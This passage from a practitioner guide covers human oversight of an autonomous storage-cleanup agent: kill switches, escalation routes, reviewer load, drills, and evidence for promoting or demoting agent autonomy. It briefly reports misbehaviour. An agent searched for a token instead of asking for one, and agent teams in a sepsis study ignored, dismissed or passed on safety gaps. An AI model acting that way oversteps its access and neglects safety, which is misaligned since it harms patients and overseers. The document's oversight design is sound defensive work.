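Financial regulators already require limits of this kind. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its case against Knight under this rule. The rule does not explicitly require a manual stop.

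EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, though it cannot reverse completed trades. The regulation also requires the equivalent of a circuit breaker, although it doesn't use that term. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, which legally limits part of the time to detect.

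Article 14 of the EU AI Act extends the idea beyond finance. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

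The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, so some agents that run production systems may fall under Article 14. An agent that deletes an online shop's unused storage almost certainly does not, so its owners will have to decide for themselves how it stops.

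## Getting an escalation to a person who can act on it

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused the two, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. As its designers intended, the software shut down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup system processed the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

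The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes four levels of technical support at NATS, the air traffic company. When the system failed, its stop condition worked, but the problem took more than four hours to reach somebody who could solve it. Meanwhile, staff entering flight plans by hand could process only about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people.

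| Level | Who | When they became involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers on site around the clock | Immediately |
| 2 | A system expert, on call at home | Tried remotely first, then took 1.5 hours to reach the site |
| 3 | A design expert, not on call | After more than 3 hours |
| 4 | The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft | After more than 4 hours |

Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call. The NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes before they called, so an earlier call might have led to a slower diagnosis, but it would probably still have saved hours. PocketOS similarly waited about two days to reach the right person at Railway for a recovery that took 30 minutes.

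The review found that NATS engineers called the design expert so late because they followed the escalation protocol. It also found that NATS made decisions jointly during incidents, so no one person was accountable for managing the response. BTW Media reports that the review's 34 recommendations covered incident command and calling in suppliers, and that the last of them were formally closed in June 2026.

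### Specifying the route

The storage team needs at least two escalation routes because only some escalations can safely wait. A request to approve a deletion can wait for days, since the agent won't delete the volume until somebody answers. But if a user tries to open a volume that the agent has already deleted, somebody needs to respond while the deletion can still be undone. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

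| | Request to approve a deletion | Failed attempt to open a deleted volume |
|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Head of the team that owns the data, until 17:00 | Storage on-call engineer, 5 minutes to acknowledge |
| Second recipient | That person's deputy, until noon the next day | Last week's on-call engineer, 5 minutes |
| Third recipient | None | Head of the storage team, 10 minutes |
| If nobody answers | Keep the volume | Keep the agent stopped, suspend all permanent erasure and continue paging |
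| What the recipient may do | Approve, refuse, ask for a backup first or pause the agent | Stop every agent, restore volumes and call the cloud provider |

The default in the last column has to suspend permanent erasure because the seven-day undo period keeps running after the agent is stopped. Otherwise, the cloud provider could erase the data before anyone answers the escalation.

Each recipient should be a role, such as "storage on-call engineer", with a schedule showing who holds it at any given hour. At PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, the second recipient is the person who was first on call the week before, according to its *Escalation Policies*. That person probably remembers any recent problems.

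The deadline to acknowledge an escalation depends on how much downtime the service is allowed. Google's *Being On-Call* gives the example of a service with a 99.99% availability target, which leaves about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, so the on-call engineer has to respond within minutes. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* gives a default timeout of 30 minutes. A team that left it unchanged could use more than two quarters' allowance before the software contacted a second person.

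In PagerDuty's software, an acknowledgement also stops the escalation. This avoids waking several people for a problem that one of them is handling, but it does not help if that person gets stuck. The escalation route therefore needs a second deadline, for making progress. At NATS, engineers were working on the fault from the start, but if NATS had moved the problem up a level after every 30 minutes without a diagnosis, the manufacturer would have heard about it after 90 minutes.

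### When nobody answers

PagerDuty's software skips any level where nobody is on call and notifies the next. This avoids delay, but it can hide a gap in the schedule, because the person notified may not realise that nobody was on call at the level before. The software can repeat the whole route up to nine times. With two levels and the default timeout, that takes ten hours. The incident then stays assigned to the last person, and the notifications stop.

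A similar Datadog product has an option that could be worse. In *Escalation Policies*, the team can have the software mark a page as "Resolved" if nobody has answered it after every step. That keeps the list of open pages tidy, but a missed emergency then looks the same as one that somebody fixed. The storage team should leave this option off and give unanswered escalations their own status.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, requires the system to deny a pending action if nobody answers in time. In one example, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within ten minutes. Besanson argues that allowing the action by default would remove human oversight whenever reviewers were busiest. A ten-minute limit could be a nuisance for a purchasing department whose managers are often in meetings, but the department can resubmit a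 refused order.

### Authority to act

The person who receives an escalation may understand the problem and still be unable to act on it. At NATS, the Level 3 engineers knew the most about each system but were not permitted to change live systems, so they had to work through a Level 1 or Level 2 engineer. That rule may have good safety reasons, but it means an escalation has to reach two people before anything can change. NATS also had trouble verifying the Level 2 engineer's login details during the failure.

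The storage team should list the decisions each recipient can make without asking anyone, and check that the recipient's login allows them to carry those decisions out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, recommends that reviewers have authority to stop agents or roll back their actions. Besanson quotes a similar requirement from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which overseers of high-risk systems must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

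The authority to refuse also needs protection from pressure. If the head of the graphics team refuses a deletion and the storage manager can approve it anyway to save $8 a month, the refusal has little effect. One solution is to let a refusal stand unless a manager senior to both people overrules it in writing.

### The handover note

An on-call engineer who receives only "storage agent needs attention" has to repeat the agent's investigation before making a decision. When Google's AI Operator hands an alert to a person, it posts its whole investigation history in the tool where engineers manage incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that the engineer can then continue the investigation instead of starting again. Engineers can also follow the agent's steps as it works, comment on them and redirect it.

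Google has used AI Operator on thousands of incidents but does not report how much time the handovers save. It does report results for two related tools. In an A/B test, giving engineers one likely cause and steps for checking it reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence relevant to an incident cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support, although Google does not explain how it made that comparison. Both results suggest that context speeds up a response, but neither involved a handover from an agent that had already tried and failed.

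An engineer reading an escalation at three in the morning needs a short note that starts with the decision, followed by the full history for checking details. The storage-cleanup agent and its gate could produce the following note for the accountant's archive.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Who owns the volume "for-margaret", and does that person want to keep it? |
| Deadline and default | 17:00 today; if there is no answer, the volume stays |
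| What the agent found | Idle for 14 months; ownership record lists the graphics team; largest files include "2024-tax-return.pdf" |
| What the agent tried | Searched tickets and the graphics team's staff list for a Margaret, without success |
| What is still unknown | Who Margaret is |
| Current state | No changes made; volume still attached |
| Evidence | Links to the traffic graph, ownership record and file list |

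The "still unknown" row probably helps most because it shows that the graphics team may be the wrong recipient. Somebody in accounts could answer in seconds. Without that row, the head of graphics might see a familiar team name and approve the deletion.

As with approval requests, the gate should fill in the evidence and the current state from the original systems. A note about a half-finished change must also list the steps already completed, since the engineer may need to reverse them before doing anything else.

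### How many escalations one person can handle

Suppose the storage-cleanup agent escalates 10% of its 200 nightly proposals. At three minutes each, the 20 requests take a reviewer one hour. Twelve such agents would produce 240 requests a night, or 12 hours of work. A single reviewer working eight hours a day would fall behind by 80 requests every day.

Long waits begin well before that point. Besanson treats escalations as a queue in which requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. With one reviewer, the average wait is

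wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of the working day that the reviewer spends on reviews. At three minutes each, a reviewer can handle at most 160 requests in eight hours.

| Requests in a day | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 128 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 152 | 95% | 57 minutes |

The last eight requests double the wait because requests tend to arrive in bunches and the reviewer can only catch up during spare time. At 80% load, the reviewer has 96 spare minutes a day, but at 95% only 24. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

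These are long-run averages, and a real queue would vary from day to day. If all the agents finish their lists overnight, the requests will all be waiting in the morning, and the twentieth will wait 57 minutes even if the reviewer has nothing else to do. That delay hardly matters for a deletion, but it does for an urgent action. Besanson regards an escalation as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time during which somebody could still easily undo the action.

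Two reviewers could handle requests from the twelve agents, and each would be busy 75% of the time. The average wait would be nine minutes with separate queues but about four with a shared queue, because neither reviewer would be idle while requests were waiting for the other. But with a shared queue, either reviewer must be able to judge any request, which may not be realistic when the decision depends on knowing the people involved.

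The reviewers may stop paying close attention before they run out of time. Each of the two reviewers would handle 120 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Keeping each reviewer below 50 requests a day would take five people.

Some escalations also turn into much bigger jobs. According to *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (umeshsingla, 2019), Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including follow-up, and so allows at most two per 12-hour shift. If 1% of the 240 requests became incidents of that size, they would add more than 14 hours of work a day.

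A manager who looks only at the length of the queue might not notice the overload. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output, predicts that reviewers check fewer items as the queue fills, because each minute spent on one item delays the rest. The queue may then stay short while more errors get through, so the team should also track the time spent per request and how often reviewers refuse.

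*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Pausing is the obvious choice for storage cleanup because a delay does little harm. Besanson argues that a team can't decide what its agents should escalate without also deciding how many people will answer.

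### Deciding when to ask

An agent can reduce the load by looking for an answer itself before asking, but it should limit how long it looks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each can search for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

At some point, an agent should stop searching and ask, because each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a volume's true owner appears in the company's records, and that each search finds the name half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%.

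In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking a person earlier, because the person can answer while the agent works. The agent can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that successful searches and human answers are always correct, and that the odds of finding an answer are known. A storage team would have to estimate those odds from its own records.

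The model also assumes that the agent knows something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this by giving agents tasks that lack necessary information, a gap they can discover only partway through. The results suggest that leading agents fail mainly because they misjudge when to ask, even though they have a tool for asking. Training improved this judgement in a mid-sized model. The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions, since an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than a person doing the work by hand.

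Agents in everyday use stop by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the study's summary, which CFA UK reproduces. The body of the study uses the same ratio to compare the most complex tasks with the simplest. Both could be true, but it is safer to rely on the finding that questions outnumber interruptions than on the exact ratio.

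The reasons for stopping suggest who should receive the questions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Who could probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Whoever set the task |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | An engineer with access to the system |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Whoever set the task |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The system's owner |
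| To get approval before acting | 11% | Someone with authority over the action |

Nearly half of these stops need someone who knows what the task was for, and an on-call engineer often doesn't know. The 12% that concern credentials are also encouraging, because the PocketOS agent went looking for a token when it could have asked for one. But the study doesn't count the times Claude Code should have stopped and didn't. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Another limitation is that Claude classified the reasons for stopping.

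People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, this supervision depends on somebody watching, so it doesn't suit an agent that deletes volumes overnight.

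### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, each may leave a problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also happens among agents that run on the same model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

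In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

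A language model then read the transcripts to find out what had happened. Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Some agents ignored it, argued that it didn't matter or left it to another agent. Across all five models, differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them at random, so the evidence for what caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

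Making one coding agent the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of working alone. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

Requiring the coding agents to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but two parts of the design probably contributed. An agent that never runs the finished software finds no problem to report, and the manager had no file-editing tools, so it could not easily fix a problem itself.

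The results were weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The safety lead alone added only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while the lead and the written specification together added 8.5 points. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

Storage agents could fail in a similar way. Suppose one agent deletes a volume because a copy exists elsewhere, while another deletes the copy because the original exists. Each has checked its own list correctly, but neither is responsible for ensuring that one copy survives. The storage team could make one agent responsible for comparing all twelve lists before any deletion and let it halt the others. A named person should still be accountable for the result, because the coordinating agent may share the other agents' mistakes if it runs on the same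 model.

### When an agent answers the escalation

A team with 240 requests a day will be tempted to have an agent manage the queue. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort competing requests from agents. Sorting is useful because software can combine 20 questions about the same closed project into one, add missing evidence and put the most urgent request first.

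Letting the agent that sorts escalations also answer them is dangerous. An escalation reaches the queue because fixed rules or another agent could not settle it, and a second agent with the same records is unlikely to settle it either. If the second agent approves the request anyway, the log will show an escalation and an approval, just as it would if a person had decided.

Google uses its agents' separate identities to keep them from taking actions reserved for humans. The storage team's gate could likewise require that approval for an escalated deletion come from a person's login, which agents should never have access to.

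The sorting agent should not be able to close a request or extend its deadline either. The deadlines should run in separate software, so that a request the agent wrongly puts at the bottom of the queue still goes to the next person on time. If there are too few reviewers, the system should make fewer permanent deletions rather than send reviewers fewer questions. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, can adjust when its customer-service agents escalate if staffing is tight, which may be sensible for questions about reservations but not for permanent deletions.

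## Testing the escalation paths and changing how much the agent may do

Google once simulated an earthquake that cut off its headquarters in Mountain View. The software that tracks internal approvals moved to another site, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and out of reach. They were also the only people who could change who approved what. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account of its yearly disaster exercises, also reports that only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found the call, but the line could hold only 40.

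A review of the written plans would probably have missed most of these faults. The storage team's gates, limits and escalation routes may have similar faults, so the team should test them before giving the agent more freedom.

### Five tests

The team can start with the test that could do the least harm. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends deciding beforehand which fallback should start, how much disruption is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The pass conditions below are examples.

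| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs past incidents and ordinary nights through the new rules, with a dummy executor that deletes nothing | The right rule fires before the harmful action, and few ordinary nights trigger a stop |
| Planted requests | Adds worthless volumes that look like tax archives to the nightly list | The gate or the reviewer refuses each one |
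| Missing recipient | Switches off the first recipient's phone and triggers an alert | The second recipient acknowledges within ten minutes of the alert |
| Tripped limits | Exceeds each stop condition in a test account | The agent halts, the alert arrives, and the agent stays off until somebody resets it |
| Restart | Stops the agent halfway through a change, then brings it back | The engineer finds the unfinished change, and a named person authorises a small first run |

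Passing a replay is weak evidence if the team wrote its rules from the same incidents. The team should therefore withhold a few incidents from the people who write the rules. Replays can't show what would have happened after a different action, because the recording contains only the consequences of what people did. AWS also recommends shadow testing, in which an agent works on a copy of live inputs without affecting users. This at least covers situations nobody has seen before.

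Planted requests test the team's own reviewers using the method of Anthropic's permission-prompt study. One a week gives 52 results a year. If reviewers refuse half of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%, and a single quarter's results would give an even less precise estimate. Reviewers should know that the team plants requests, but not when. If a miss counts against them personally, they may protect themselves by refusing everything.

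The team should test both the gate and the reviewer. Jarmak recommends removing each component the gate depends on, one at a time, in a contained environment. The team should also try expired approvals and edited requests, and check that a refused action, such as a deletion, fails by every route.

To test what happens when recipients are missing, Google keeps key staff, experts and managers out of its exercises. During the simulated earthquake, offices elsewhere had to take over on-call work, but the setting that would redirect alerts to them depended on a system the earthquake had disabled. Checking that the second recipient's phone number was correct would not have revealed this. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* also recommends testing delayed approvals, because a workflow can fail even when all its software is working.

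People may hide a fault in a procedure by working around it. In another exercise, a Google data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without its usual approvers. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Observers should record such a workaround as a failure of the procedure, since the next shift may not include anyone willing to do the same.

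Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in production systems. Google also breaks live systems in its exercises, which have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. It requires a plan for reversing each test and staffs a command centre that can intervene. Owners who know their service would fail can exclude it from the test, but Google counts it as having failed.

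AWS is more cautious. It recommends running fault experiments outside production at least monthly, and a larger exercise for the operations team each quarter. The storage team can follow this advice when testing deletion limits if the test account uses the same executor as production. Alert tests have to use the real phones and schedules.

The restart test should also cover the period without the agent. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, proposes an "unplug-the-agent" drill, in which the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over as quickly as the work requires. The agent's own measurements would not show whether the staff's skills had faded. The storage team's drill should time the restoration of a deleted volume, because somebody must be able to do that within seven days. The team does not need to delete 200 volumes by hand.

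### Measuring whether problems reach a person

Between drills, the team can track five measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions escalated | Dangerous actions that reached a person, divided by all dangerous actions | Nobody knows the full number of dangerous actions |
| Escalations needed | Escalations that required a person's judgement or knowledge, divided by all escalations | An agent that rarely asks can score well |
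| Time to acknowledge | Minutes from the trigger until a person accepts the problem, including the slowest cases | The person who accepts it may be unable to fix it |
| Approval rate | Requests approved, divided by all requests, including refused and expired ones | Reviewers may not be reading |
| Chance discoveries | Problems found outside any defined path, divided by all problems found | The number also falls if people stop looking |

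The first measure is the hardest to estimate. The storage-cleanup agent makes 6,000 proposals in a 30-day month, of which about six are wrong. Checking a random 300 that it did not escalate would take 15 hours and probably find no wrong ones. Planted requests give a better estimate because the team knows how many it planted. Jarmak also suggests sampling most heavily where misses seem likely, then weighting the results to match the agent's normal mix of work.

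For the second measure, the team has to decide what makes an escalation unnecessary. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* reports that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people detected. An approval request is harder to judge than an alarm, because the agent may have been right to ask even if the reviewer approved. For example, a reviewer may spend three minutes confirming that a tax archive is obsolete before approving its deletion.

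The team should record how long a problem takes to reach somebody who can solve it, as well as the time to acknowledge, which can be short even during a serious failure. When the UK flight-planning software failed, engineers on site responded immediately, but the manufacturer didn't hear about it for more than four hours.

A very high approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is reading the agent's proposals. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and one who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%, a difference of six refusals a month. A high rate can also hide corrections. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after fixing its time range or target, so the agent would repeat those errors if it worked alone. The team should count unmodified approvals separately and check them against planted requests and later reversals.

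Chance discoveries are the best sign that implicit checks are still protecting the system, because the other four measures mostly describe problems that entered a designed escalation path. If an engineer happens to open an old dashboard and sees that a payroll volume has vanished, the designed paths have failed, and the engineer has caught the problem through a check that nobody is assigned to repeat.

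*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests that such failures are common. In 19 of the 36 publicly documented AI incidents it examined, no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. Some of those audits may have been planned, so fewer than 19 incidents may have been discovered purely by chance. The sample is also limited to public incidents, which are more serious than most.

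A fall in the number of mistakes found by chance is a good sign only if people are still looking. Once the agent takes over, engineers stop browsing the storage list, so the number could drop to zero while mistakes continue. If volumes planted as a test also go unnoticed, a count of zero is weak evidence that the mistakes have stopped.

### Google's nightly tests

Google tests its operations agents every night on recent incidents from its own systems. A language model grades each agent's investigation, including the tools it used, against examples that experts have checked. Ordinary code scores the final action, which must match the expert-checked answer exactly. An agent that recommends a rollback gets no credit unless it names the right program and version. Google uses the results to help decide whether a new release of the agent can go ahead.

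Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of test data. Software labels bronze data by simple rules, human experts verify gold data, and silver data comes from software that Google has calibrated against the gold data. The grade matters because an agent tested against wrong answers may look better or worse than it is. Google regularly selects a varied set of incidents for experts to check, so that the gold data covers more than common faults.

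Some gold labels come from the suggested fixes that on-call engineers check after an incident. A tired engineer might accept a wrong suggestion, and the agent would then earn credit for repeating it. Exact matching can also penalize the agent for proposing a different remedy that would have worked.

At Google, an agent starts at L2, where a person approves each action. To reach L3, where it acts alone, it must show sustained, statistically significant success on gold data for specific, well-bounded situations. Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires or how long the agent must maintain it.

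Other frameworks also promote an agent one kind of work at a time. As Jarmak points out, hundreds of clean service restarts show nothing about whether an agent can replace passwords safely. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for repairing cloud networks that requires good results on several measures at once, including rollbacks and how often people overrule the agent. The system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults alone, but the paper gives no promotion thresholds either. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires a person to authorise each promotion on the record.

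Little evidence supports the published thresholds for changing how much an agent may do. Jarmak traces one proposed threshold, 95% of actions approved without changes, to an article that reported no measurements for it. For rare mistakes, the team can calculate how much evidence it needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes n deletions and every one is correct. If its true error rate is e and the deletions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

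(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is approximately

e = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. Smaller samples need the exact equation. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that ten clean approvals cannot rule out an error rate of 25.9%. Ten trials are too few to tell a bad agent from a good one, but the next action doesn't necessarily have a 25.9% chance of failing.

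To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the storage-cleanup agent needs to make about 3,000 deletions without an error, which takes 15 nights. At its assumed error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of passing this test. An agent that makes one error in 10,000 deletions would pass 74% of the time.

How low an error rate is worth demonstrating depends on the cost of a mistake. The table uses the error rate below which a $5 review costs more than it saves, even if it catches every mistake.

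| Type of deletion | Loss per mistake | Error rate to rule out | Clean deletions needed | Nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable, and somebody always notices in time | $200 | 1 in 40 | About 120 | 1 |
| Undoable, but one mistake in ten goes unnoticed | About $5,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 15 |
| Permanent | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 150 |

Fifteen clean nights could therefore justify letting the agent make reversible deletions alone, but not permanent ones. Taneja and Weber would never let an agent take destructive actions unattended, however long its record.

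Even if the bound is valid, an agent with an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still delete about 70 wrong volumes a year.

### Why a clean record may mislead

The calculation assumes that each deletion is a separate trial. But one broken traffic monitor can make the whole night's list wrong, and for that kind of fault the agent has had only 15 trials, one per night. Fifteen clean nights cannot rule out a failure that occurs on 18% of nights, so the stop conditions still have to guard against it.

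The nights may also have been easy. *A-CPES* proposes basing promotion on evidence from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. For storage, those conditions might include a failed backup, the month-end accounts and a migration between servers. Replays and drills can reproduce some of them sooner.

A deletion counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that there was none. If the only check is a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 deletions with no reported mistakes show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 136. The team should therefore have experts thoroughly investigate a sample of deletions instead of waiting for complaints.

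Taneja and Weber also point out that when a reviewer rejects an agent's bad proposals during supervised work, the approved deletions look clean partly because of the reviewer, who will no longer be checking them after the agent is promoted. The storage team should therefore score the agent's original proposals. This only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer will still have missed some errors.

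Restarting the count after each mistake also weakens the test, because the 5% risk applies to one attempt. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would eventually get 3,000 clean deletions in a row by luck, on average after about 19,000 deletions, or around three months. Keeping the whole record is better. After one mistake, the agent then needs about 4,750 deletions, instead of 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

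Testing many agents has a similar effect. If twelve agents each had an error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed on its first attempt.

Finally, the record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and storage system that produced it. If the team installs a new model, the old deletions are evidence about the previous setup. AWS's *Operational practices for agentic AI systems* warns that reliability declines unnoticed when teams change prompts, tools or models without matching tests. A team that changes models every three months could never complete the 150 nights required for permanent deletion.

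### Sending the agent back

Teams should be slower to promote an agent than to demote it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, recommends three to eight review cycles before each promotion, but lets any team member demote the AI without formal approval. The difference is justified because a night of extra reviews does far less harm than one wrong permanent deletion.

The storage team could set these triggers in advance.

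| Trigger | What the agent may do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A wrong but undoable deletion | Ask before each deletion of that kind until somebody finds the cause |
| A planted volume gets through the agent's automated checks, or its replay score falls below the limit | The same |
| A new model, new instructions or new tools | Ask before every deletion until it passes the replays and planted tests and has built up a new record |
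| Errors rise across several kinds of work | Read and draft proposals only |
| The agent uses a credential the team did not issue | Nothing, until security staff have investigated |

Malik's system also distinguishes local from general failures. A high failure rate for one type of incident lowers the agent's authority for that type, while a rise across all types can return the whole system to only giving advice. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking the work of coding agents, would also demote an agent automatically when its results on repeated tests get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

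Demotion creates work for reviewers, because an agent that goes back to asking before each deletion can send them as many as 200 requests a night, possibly while they are dealing with the incident that caused the demotion. *HAIF* therefore treats a shortage of reviewers as a reason for demotion too. The storage cleanup agent should then propose fewer deletions until reviewers can keep up.

### What each incident adds to the register

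After an incident, the team should ask how somebody found the problem and which defined escalation path should have raised it first. If somebody found it by luck, the team should add a row to the register of implicit checks.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why software can pass its tests and still fail in use. The written requirements may leave out something people want, or the tests may rest on wrong assumptions about the real world. Suppose the agent deletes "for-margaret". If no rule protected accountants' files, the team needs to add one. If a rule did protect them but the ownership record named the graphics team, the team needs to correct the record and check others like it, because another rule would not help.

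The team should also turn the incident into a replay test, as AWS recommends, to catch the same fault if a later model or rule change brings it back. The team can then plant a similar volume with a different name, because a rule that matches only "for-margaret" will miss "for-david".

Some rows in the register will list a replacement mechanism that has never been triggered. The danger may be rare or the mechanism may be broken, and the team can find out which only by running a drill. The register should therefore record when each mechanism last caught a real problem and when it last passed a test.
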